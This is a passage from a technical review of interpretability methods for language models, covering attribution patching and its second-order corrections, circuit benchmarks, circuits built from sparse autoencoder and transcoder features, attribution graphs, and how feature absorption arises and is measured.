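compares the first omitted term with the estimate. When it is near zero, the estimate is probably sound, and when it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It also raised many false alarms, since only 36% of the flagged components were that far off.

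The correction simply adds the omitted term:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The full Hessian would be far too large to compute, but the formula only needs the Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$, which a second backward pass provides. In total, this takes a little under three times as much compute as attribution patching. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into $K$ steps and correct each step, which shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$.

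In the $\tanh$ example, one correction moves the estimate only from $-0.005$ to $-0.027$, because the curvature on a plateau is also close to zero. However, the reliability score of 4.0 would reveal the problem. Five steps give $-0.95$ and take ten backward passes, the same number as integrated gradients with ten points, which gave $-0.80$.

The table shows how far the estimates for attention heads were from the exact patching results in Zhang and Wang's experiments. Each figure is the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. Integrated gradients here follow a separate path for each head, which would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on the largest models.

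| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual completion | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |

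The correction works very well in some settings and hardly at all in others. On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single step overshot. The error on the factual tasks is harder to explain. Integrated gradients along one head's path should converge on the exact effect, so an error still around 40% with 10 points may have some source other than curvature. On Pythia-410M, going from 10 points to 35 didn't reduce the error either.

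Circuit discovery depends most on selecting the right heads. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, which helps detect the repeated name, has the seventh-largest exact effect on the Mary and John task, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the one-step correction moved it up to 12th. The correction also raised the overlap with the top 20 heads from exact patching from 95% to 100%. On the task of completing a later year, the five-step version raised the overlap among the top five heads from 70% to 83%. The ranking of all 144 heads on the Mary and John task barely changed, so the correction mainly helps with heads near the boundary of the circuit.

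It is less clear how much of this applies to latents. Zhang and Wang note that a sparse autoencoder's encoder has its own nonlinearity, which adds curvature, and they leave measuring that curvature to future work. They tested about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2 small. The plain first-order estimates already correlated with exact patching at 0.9996 or higher, and the correction removed over 80% of the small remaining error. However, this test measured how latents affect the model's output, and that path begins after the encoder. The path from one latent to another in a later layer would pass through the second latent's encoder.

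### How the methods rank in late 2026

Methods can be ranked by how faithful their circuits are and by how accurate their individual estimates are. The usual benchmark for faithfulness is *MIB*, which covers twelve combinations of model and task. It measures the faithfulness of circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's components, then summarizes the curve of faithfulness against circuit size with two scores. CPR is the area under the curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better). A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0.

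EAP-IG had the best average of the methods in the benchmark's original 2025 comparison, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues. Seth and colleagues also recommend it as the default in their toolkit, *CircuitKIT* (2026). The toolkit includes a variant, EAP-GP, that needs about twice as much compute and can help where EAP-IG's straight path crosses saturated regions. Relevance patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses alongside EAP-IG, needs only one backward pass. It replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total attribution constant from layer to layer.

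A learned mask now tops the official leaderboard. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give every component a trainable score. At each training step they pick a random circuit size, turn the scores into a soft mask of that size, blend corrupted activations into the components the mask excludes, and adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. They prove that the gradient at the first step is the usual product of gradient and activation change, so gradient attribution is roughly what this method would produce if training stopped after that step. They also prove that one step averaged over all sizes amounts to a form of integrated gradients.

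Arora, Acharya and colleagues' method has an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, but an exact match to the full model would give a value of 1. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which introduces a competing method, separated the area below 1 from the area above it and found that most of the lead came from circuits that show the behaviour more strongly than the full model. A high CPR shows that a method is good at finding components that promote the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the circuit resembles the model's own computation. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a measure of how often the circuit prefers the right answer, on which their method also does well.

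Zhang and Wang's five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six settings. The exception was the Mary and John task in Gemma 2 2B, where EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.29 and the correction had 2.15. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use no corrupted prompts and instead look for directions that the gradients share across paraphrases of a prompt. On twelve tasks in two small models, their method matched or beat the EAP family.

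The most accurate recent estimates of individual effects combine gradient estimates with a few exact measurements. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that on any one prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Its method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components exactly and shifts all the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. It uses the remaining time to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. In Gemma 2 9B, this gave 17–26% less error than using the same time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. It was also more accurate than the second-order corrections and integrated gradients at the settings tested. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less reliable, reducing the error in average effects by at least 75% on factual completion but increasing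 it by 52% on the Mary and John task in one model. Guided-AP has not yet been tested on latents.

A method can also find more faithful circuits but estimate effects less accurately. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) changes how gradients pass through the attention softmax in order to find more faithful circuits. When Zhang and Wang used this method to estimate the effects of single heads, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

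### A correct estimate for the wrong unit

All the errors so far come from estimating an ablation's effect, and they are measured against exact patching. Absorption raises a different problem. If "dog" replaces "short" in the corrupted prompt and the "short" latent has absorbed the letter direction, the "starts with S" latent is zero on both prompts, so $\delta = 0$. Attribution patching, integrated gradients along the latent's own path and the second-order correction all multiply by $\delta$, so they give the latent a score of zero.

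That score is correct because it matches exact patching, so more steps or a better gradient would not change it. If the model does use a general letter feature here, the mistake is in the choice of what to ablate. The near-perfect correlations that Zhang and Wang found for latents in GPT-2 small are not evidence against this mistake, since a method could attribute the whole effect to the "short" latent and still agree perfectly with exact patching.

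## Circuits whose parts are sparse features

To build a circuit out of latents, a researcher must first make them part of the model's computation. Marks and colleagues insert SAEs without changing any activation, and they average the results over a dataset. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and draws a separate graph for each prompt. Absorption would look different in the two kinds of circuit.

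### Inserting the autoencoders

Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They used separate SAEs for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. At each of these points, they replaced the activation with the sum of its latents $f_i$ multiplied by their decoder directions $v_i$, a bias and the SAE's error $\varepsilon$. The model's output stays the same, but each latent and the error are now separate variables, and backpropagation gives a gradient for each.

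This needs one precaution. If a latent rises, the error $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$ falls by exactly as much, and the latent's gradient comes out as zero. Marks and colleagues therefore hold the error constant when they compute gradients for the latents. The result is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = \nabla_x m \cdot v_i$$

where $m$ is the measure of behaviour, here a difference between the log probabilities of two verb forms. A latent's attribution patching score is this gradient times the change in its activation between the two prompts. The encoder direction affects only the change in activation, and the decoder direction affects only the gradient. A "short" latent therefore gets credit for everything in its decoder direction, including any letter direction it has absorbed.

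### From scores to a circuit

The rest of the method has four steps:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store every latent and error. A node is one latent, or one error term, at one token position.
2. Estimate each node's effect on $m$ if it took its value from the corrupted prompt. Marks and colleagues use integrated gradients with ten points, because plain attribution patching underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.
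3. Average each node's effect over the dataset, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold $T_N$ in absolute size.
4. Score the edges between the remaining nodes and keep those above a second threshold, $T_E$.

For an edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$, the score is

$$\nabla_d m \;\cdot\; \nabla_u d \;\cdot\; (u' - u)$$

From right to left, the factors are how much $u$ changes between the prompts, how much $d$ responds to $u$, and how much the output responds to $d$. Part of the influence of one layer's residual stream on the next layer's passes through the attention and MLP nodes between them. Marks and colleagues subtract that part to avoid counting it twice.

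An error node can be at either end of an edge. If an early latent affects the output through something that a later SAE failed to reconstruct, the circuit has an edge from that latent to the later SAE's error node.

When no corrupted prompt is available, Marks and colleagues replace each value with zero. They used this version on text contexts that an algorithm had clustered. One cluster involved continuing a sequence, as in "A3 … A" followed by 4. Its circuit contained latents for succession in general and several latents that each detect one pattern. A circuit can therefore include both general and specific latents when both are active.

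### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on prompts such as "The girl that the teacher sees", where the next verb should be "has" rather than "have". In Pythia-70M, circuits made of latents were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. The gap was wider in Gemma 2 2B, where about 500 nodes in the latent circuit accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 50,000 neurons accounted for half. But removing the residual stream's error nodes severely reduced the performance that a latent circuit of any size could reach. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

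Removing a few circuit nodes from the otherwise intact model was enough to eliminate its performance on the task, even with every error term left in place. Doing the same with neurons required removing hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma 2 2B.

Raising the node threshold until 86 nodes remained for Pythia-70M and 223 for Gemma 2 2B made the circuits small enough to label by hand. In both circuits, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative clause ends and pass the number information to the verb. Gemma 2 2B also has latents that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track the number of its main noun. These accounts are plausible, but each circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the labelled part explains about a fifth of the behaviour.

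Marks and colleagues also left the early layers out of the faithfulness scores, evaluating only the last two thirds of each circuit. They did this because early latents mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit. A latent for a single word, such as "short", would often fall in the excluded third.

Marks and colleagues also ran a more practical test of the labels, on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it mostly learned gender. They judged 55 of the 67 latents in its circuit irrelevant to profession and removed them. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy on gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing the 55 latents that most affected gender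 predictions, chosen using labelled data, gave the same 88.5% on profession. So the labels were good enough to sort latents into two broad groups, which is easier than deciding whether one latent represents a word, its first letter or both.

### A graph for one prompt

SAE latents have a disadvantage in circuits. Between a latent before an MLP layer and a latent after it lie thousands of neurons with nonlinear responses, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. Transcoders avoid this by standing in for the MLP layer itself. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to later layers too:

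$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ the activations of that layer's latents, and $\hat y^\ell$ the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that when each layer has its own ordinary transcoder, the same latent tends to reappear in layer after layer. A cross-layer transcoder can represent that latent once.

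Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder simply took over from the research model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the test cases. To study a given prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model:

- They add the transcoder's error on this prompt back into each MLP output as a constant.
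- They freeze the attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position draws from the others.
- They freeze the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each attention or MLP part.

On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original. The only nonlinearity left is each latent's own threshold. The direct effect of one latent on another is therefore linear, and a formula gives it exactly:

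$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (e_t)^\top J^{\,\ell\to\ell_t}\, d_s^{\,\ell}$$

The source latent $s$ has activation $a_s$ and writes $d_s^{\,\ell}$, its decoder direction for layer $\ell$. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives that carries this vector along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads to the target's layer and position. The encoder direction $e_t$ then determines how much of the resulting vector counts towards the target $t$. If the source's activation is 3 and the sum is 0.4, the edge is 1.2, and setting the source to zero would lower the target's input by 1.2. A latent's incoming edges add up to the value that JumpReLU compares with its threshold.

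For two latents at the same token position, with no attention head involved, the formula is close to the earlier one in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. In that paper, an edge is the source's activation, which depends on the prompt, times the dot product of the source's decoder direction and the target's encoder direction, which doesn't. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the Jacobian version to ordinary per-layer transcoders in a model that also takes images.

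A graph that freezes attention does not show why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and it answered "B". The graph traced the answer to latents for the token after "(B", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information influenced which tokens the heads attended to.

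### Error nodes without a past

In an attribution graph, an error node is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. Error nodes in Marks and colleagues' circuits have input edges, but Ameisen and colleagues state that those in attribution graphs only have output edges, to later latents and the model's output, so tracing backwards stops at them.

Error nodes leave gaps in the graph on ordinary prompts, and on unusual ones they can hide nearly everything. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled capitalization and spelling, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

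Reconstruction error and feature absorption are separate problems. If the transcoder fails to reconstruct the letter direction on the token "short", the missing part becomes an error node, so a reader can see that something is unexplained. But the reconstruction can be perfect if a "short" latent has absorbed the direction, and the graph then appears complete.

### Pruning and grouping

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total over all paths between each pair of nodes is

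$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

A node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output logits, with each logit weighted by its probability. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then keeps the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Path strengths are computed from absolute values, so a latent that suppresses the answer can remain after pruning as easily as one that promotes it.

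For one acronym prompt, the default threshold kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from latents and tokens rather than from errors or pruned nodes. A looser threshold kept 236 nodes and raised the score to 0.87. On longer prompts, researchers may also compute only part of the graph in the first place. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes edges for at most the 7,500 most influential latents.

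Even a pruned graph is hard to read, so people group latents with similar roles into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues' main example involves first letters. The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, including latents that promote a D. Ameisen and colleagues put the three in one supernode because only the word's initial D matters for this prompt.

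The supernode diagram shows a path from a word to its first letter. It would look the same whether the model had stored the D with the word or the "Digital" latents had absorbed a general "starts with D" feature. Ameisen and colleagues did not set out to distinguish these cases.

They check their graphs by changing a supernode's activations in the real model, and the effects mostly match the graphs. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent. But such tests are weak evidence against absorption. Ameisen and colleagues point out that with attention frozen, an experiment will almost always confirm a direct edge, because it applies the same decoder and encoder directions that define the edge. Turning down the "Digital" latents would remove the D under either mechanism.

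Ameisen and colleagues tried grouping latents automatically, by decoder direction or by shared connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Later tools automate parts of the work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that makes supernodes less work to label, and *ADAG* (2026) has a language model write the descriptions. A tool that groups latents by word would leave an absorbed letter in the word's supernode.

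### Only active latents become nodes

An attribution graph contains the prompt's tokens, the output logits, the error nodes and the latents active on that prompt. Leaving out the millions of inactive latents keeps the graph manageable, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an inactive latent can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" latents are active by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model gives a made-up answer about a partly familiar name, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" latents are off, but the graph normally omits them.

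Ameisen and colleagues find such latents by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin" and considering every latent active on at least one of them. The same comparison would help with absorption, because a "starts with S" latent that fires on "snake" but not on "short" would show up as a difference between the two graphs. But the "can't answer" latents are off because the model has suppressed something, whereas an absorbed parent latent can be off while the model still represents the feature.

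Marks and colleagues' method is a little less strict because a latent's score depends on how its activation changes between two prompts. The "starts with S" latent is zero on "short" and stays at zero when "dog" replaces that word, so it gets no score. If "snake" replaces "short" instead, the latent rises to a positive value and can get a score.

*Circuit Tracing* discusses two related defects among its limitations. The first is feature splitting, in which latents are more specific than the concept a researcher cares about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, and latents became less general as the transcoder grew. The second defect is absorption, in which specific latents "steal credit from more general features" and leave holes in them. Their example is a latent for US cities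 except New York and Los Angeles. They did not measure how often this happens in their graphs or how much credit moves. They suggest that hierarchical training methods may help, and for now they group latents by hand.

### One prompt or many

Averaging over a dataset, as Marks and colleagues do, changes which latents stay in the circuit. Suppose a dataset has 25 words starting with S, each paired with a word that starts with another letter, and the letter direction adds 2 to the score for every S word. The "starts with S" latent supplies that direction for 24 of the words, and a "short" latent has absorbed it for the last.

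| | Graph for "short" | Average over 25 words |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" latent | 0 | 1.92 |
| "short" latent, letter part only | 2.00 | 0.08 |

A graph for the single prompt attributes the letter entirely to the "short" latent. In the dataset average, the "short" latent falls below a node threshold of 0.1, the value Marks and colleagues used for their 86-node circuit, and only the general latent is left. If the model does use a general letter feature, the circuit from the average describes the model better, but that circuit no longer accounts for "short".

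Averaging doesn't help if absorption is common. If 12 of the 25 words had absorbing latents, the general latent's average would fall to 1.04. Each of the 12 absorbing latents would contribute 0.08 and drop out, so the circuit would lose nearly half of the letter's effect without showing which latents carried it.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines graphs from several prompts that word the same fact differently. It adds up each latent's scores over all positions in a prompt, divides by the prompt's median and drops latents whose activations move in opposite directions on different prompts. It then pools the scores with a power mean, whose exponent can be chosen to favour either latents that recur across wordings or latents that are strong on any one of them. This should remove quirks of phrasing. But the prompts would have to vary the word itself to reveal absorption, because if they all ask about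 the spelling of "short", the absorbing latent recurs every time and the general one never appears.

Ameisen and colleagues also try to describe connections that hold across all prompts. The dot product of one latent's decoder directions with another's encoder direction does not depend on the prompt, but many large values connect latents that never fire together. They therefore weight each connection by how often and how strongly the two latents fire together in a large body of text. This makes the connections easier to interpret, but the averaging hides the words on which a general latent fails to fire. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds attribution graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. They write that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs for single inputs into one account of a task.

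### When an ablation changes which latents are active

The set of active latents can also change during an experiment. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied this in TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ latents with the highest encoder scores at each position. The SAEs for Pythia-70M, for example, keep 16 of 32,768. Li set one latent to zero and checked which latents were active in the SAE one layer later. In five public pairs of SAEs, the set of active latents changed in 74–89% of cases.

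A standard attribution graph cannot predict this because it holds the set of active latents fixed. When a latent newly passes the cutoff, its value jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff, but the graph predicts no change. Latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73–84% of the total change, measured by its squared size.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, uses the same derivatives to predict the new encoder score of every latent, active or not, and then picks the top $k$ again. The table gives the median error after zeroing one latent, relative to the size of the true change in activations. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

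| SAE pair | Standard graph | Selecting again |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 to 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 to 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 to 5 | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 to 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3 to 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| The same model and layers, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The last row shows that the problem depends heavily on the type of SAE. A ReLU latent rises smoothly from zero, so crossing the cutoff hardly matters. Ameisen and colleagues' JumpReLU latents do jump at their thresholds, but Li did not measure any, so the size of the error in their graphs is unknown.

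Better predictions of the latents did not give better predictions of the model's output. Li wrote each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M at layer 4 and compared the result with the real effect of the ablation on subject-verb agreement. The standard graph was off by 0.146 logits on average and the margin graph by 0.285, which is worse than the 0.237-logit error from predicting no effect.

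The explanation is that Li's test held the SAE's error term at its value from before the ablation. When one latent replaces another in the top $k$, the reconstruction shifts by a large amount even if the model's activation has barely moved. In the real model, the error shifts the other way and cancels the excess, but in Li's test nothing cancelled it. Much of the switching between latents therefore comes from the SAE's selection rule and has little to do with what the model computes. Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement model also holds its errors constant, so it might similarly exaggerate the effects of latents that switch on or off.

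The cutoff also affects which latents appear in a graph. Li trained SAEs on the same model from different random seeds and tried to reconstruct one SAE's graph from another's latents. The reconstruction score was 0.85 with all of the second SAE's latents and 0.47 with only its active ones. Adding back the 10% of its inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference.

Li did not look at absorption, but the encoder scores provide a simple check for it. If the "starts with S" latent falls just short of the cutoff on "short", it might well return to the graph in another training run. If its score is far below the cutoff, absorption becomes a more likely explanation for its absence.

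## How feature absorption arises and how it is measured

Absorption is a side effect of training an SAE to be sparse. Whenever a child feature is present, its parent is too, so the child's latent can write both directions and the parent's latent can stay off. Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the training loss in a simple case and measure how often it happens in SAEs for real language models.

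### Why sparsity rewards absorption

The proof uses a parent feature $f_1$ ("starts with S") and a child feature $f_2$ ("short"), which are orthogonal unit vectors. The model's activation is $f_1 + f_2$ on "short" and $f_1$ on every other word starting with S. The SAE has no biases, and a latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder direction with the model's activation, or zero if the product is negative.

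Chanin and colleagues compare SAEs that differ only in a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

Each latent represents one feature when $\delta = 0$, and absorption is complete when $\delta = 1$. At complete absorption, the child latent writes both the parent and child feature directions, and the negative term in the parent latent's encoder turns the parent latent off whenever the child feature is present.

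On "snake", the parent latent has activation 1 and the child latent 0, so the reconstruction is $f_1$, as it should be. On "short", the child latent has activation 1, and the parent latent has

$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta$$

The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The $\delta$ cancels. Reconstruction is perfect at every level of absorption, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to avoid it.

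The sparsity penalty, however, does depend on $\delta$. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent is. The average total activation of the two latents is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sp}} = p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

Its derivative with respect to $\delta$ is $-p_{11}$, which is negative as long as the child feature ever occurs, so more absorption always lowers the loss. With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, the penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption.

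In this proof, the child latent's decoder direction gets longer as $\delta$ rises, but many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. In those SAEs, the child latent must fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to write the same vector. As $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, total activation on "short" then falls from 2 to about 1.41, rather than to 1, so absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty, but by less.

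The proof only compares SAEs within this one family, so it does not show that training must end at $\delta = 1$.

### A toy model with four features

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial activations made from four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present 25% of the time, and each of the other three was present 5% of the time. The SAE had four latents, exactly enough for one per feature.

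When the features occurred independently, the SAE did this perfectly. In the second experiment, feature 1 could occur only when feature 0 did, though it still occurred 5% of the time overall. This time the SAE learned the pattern from the proof. The latent for feature 0 no longer fired when feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 contained both features. The latents for the two independent features were unaffected. A shortage of latents can't explain the result, since the SAE had the same number in both experiments.

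Absorption also occurs without a penalty on total activation. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a second toy model, with 12 features, using a batch TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed average number of latents per input, here two. If one latent can represent what would otherwise take two, the SAE can use the other latent for something else and reconstruct the input more accurately.

### Partial absorption

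In real models, a feature's strength probably varies from one input to the next. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent feature vary a little, the SAE learned a compromise:

| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. The child latent writes both features in a fixed ratio, so it cannot track changes in the parent feature's strength. If its decoder direction has length 1, an activation of 1.27 supplies 1.00 of the child feature and about 0.78 of the parent feature. The parent latent supplies the remaining 0.22 in the second row and 0.12 in the third. In the last row nothing remains, so it switches off.

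Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent still fired alongside the child latent, but with an activation of 0.67 instead of 1.00. This matters for language models because many of their features occur together often but not always.

### Why an optimal dictionary avoids parent-child pairs

Dorrell (2026) reaches a more general result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* by asking which sets of latents can be optimal. Dorrell makes no assumption about how the data arose. The analysis uses the standard loss, with decoder directions of length 1, but allows the best possible activations for each input, whether or not an encoder could compute them.

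At any optimum, even a local one, each pair of latents has to meet a condition. For a parent latent $P$ and a child latent $C$, let $\theta$ be the angle between their decoder directions, $z_C$ the child latent's activation, and $\bar z_C$ its average. The condition is that $-\cos\theta$ lies within the range of

$$\frac{z_C - \bar z_C}{\bar z_C}$$

over the inputs on which $P$ is silent. This quantity is $-1$ whenever the child latent is silent. If the child latent fires only when the parent latent does, it is silent on all of these inputs, and the range shrinks to the single value $-1$. Then $\cos\theta$ must be 1, which means that both latents write the same direction. A parent latent and a child latent with different directions can therefore never be part of an optimal solution.

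Absorption removes the problem because the parent latent no longer fires on "short", so the inputs on which the parent is inactive now include some on which the child latent fires. The range then extends from $-1$ to well above zero, and the two latents can coexist. In effect, absorption turns a hierarchy into two mutually exclusive categories, "short" and "starts with S but is not one of the absorbed words".

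Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test, no pair violated it on text like the SAE's training data, but some pairs did on code and on French and German text. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

The absence of parent-child pairs among an SAE's latents is therefore weak evidence about whether the model itself represents hierarchies, because the training objective would remove such pairs anyway. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and Dorrell derived it for the basic loss, not for TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. Peng and colleagues prove that large enough SAEs can recover general and specific features together, so their proof must rest on different assumptions.

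### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues found the clearest case of absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, where the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". The latent comes from an SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. This SAE covers layer 3 and has about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 59 activate per token.

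Latent 6510, which fires on words that start with S, has an F1 score of 0.81. This score combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S words it fires on. On "short", latent 6510 does not fire, and latent 1085, which is specific to that word, fires instead. This happens even though the model spells "short" correctly and a linear probe detects the S in the activation.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S words, so both contribute a similar amount of the S direction.

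Two ablations show that this contribution matters:

1. Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero on "short". The correct letter's lead over the average of the other letters dropped by more than 6 logits. No other latent had an effect of even 0.5.
2. They removed the letter direction from the latent's decoder direction $v$ before the ablation, using
$$v' = v - (v\cdot p)\,p$$
where $p$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. The ablation then took away everything the latent writes except the letter, and it no longer had a significant effect.

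The first result alone is also consistent with a model that spells "short" using information specific to that word. The second result makes this less likely, at least after layer 3, because the effect depends on a direction that the probe learned from many S words. The model could still produce this shared direction through a word-specific lookup in its first layers, which the ablations cannot rule out because they only change downstream computation.

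### The absorption rate

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter. The procedure is:

1. Train a linear probe to recognise the letter from the model's activation at the word's token, and hold back 20% of the words for testing.
2. Find the SAE's main latents for the letter. This uses a k-sparse probe, a classifier restricted to the $k$ most useful latents. Start with one latent and add another whenever it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
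3. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
4. For each of these words, estimate with integrated gradients how much ablating each latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
5. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.
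6. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the linear probe classified correctly.

For example, if the probe recognises 500 S words, the main latents miss 60 of them, and 40 of those pass step 5, the rate is 8%.

Step 2 keeps the metric from confusing absorption with ordinary feature splitting. In one SAE for layer 0, the letter L has two latents, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Together they cover the letter, and both are easy to interpret. Adding the second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, while later additions raised it by less than 0.01.

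Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They expect similar results for any F1 threshold between 0.01 and 0.05, any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, and any lead between 0.5 and 3.0. A typical absorbing latent has a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, they compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents over layers 0 to 17. The absorption rate was higher in the wider SAEs and in those with fewer latents active per token. It showed no clear trend across layers and varied greatly between letters.

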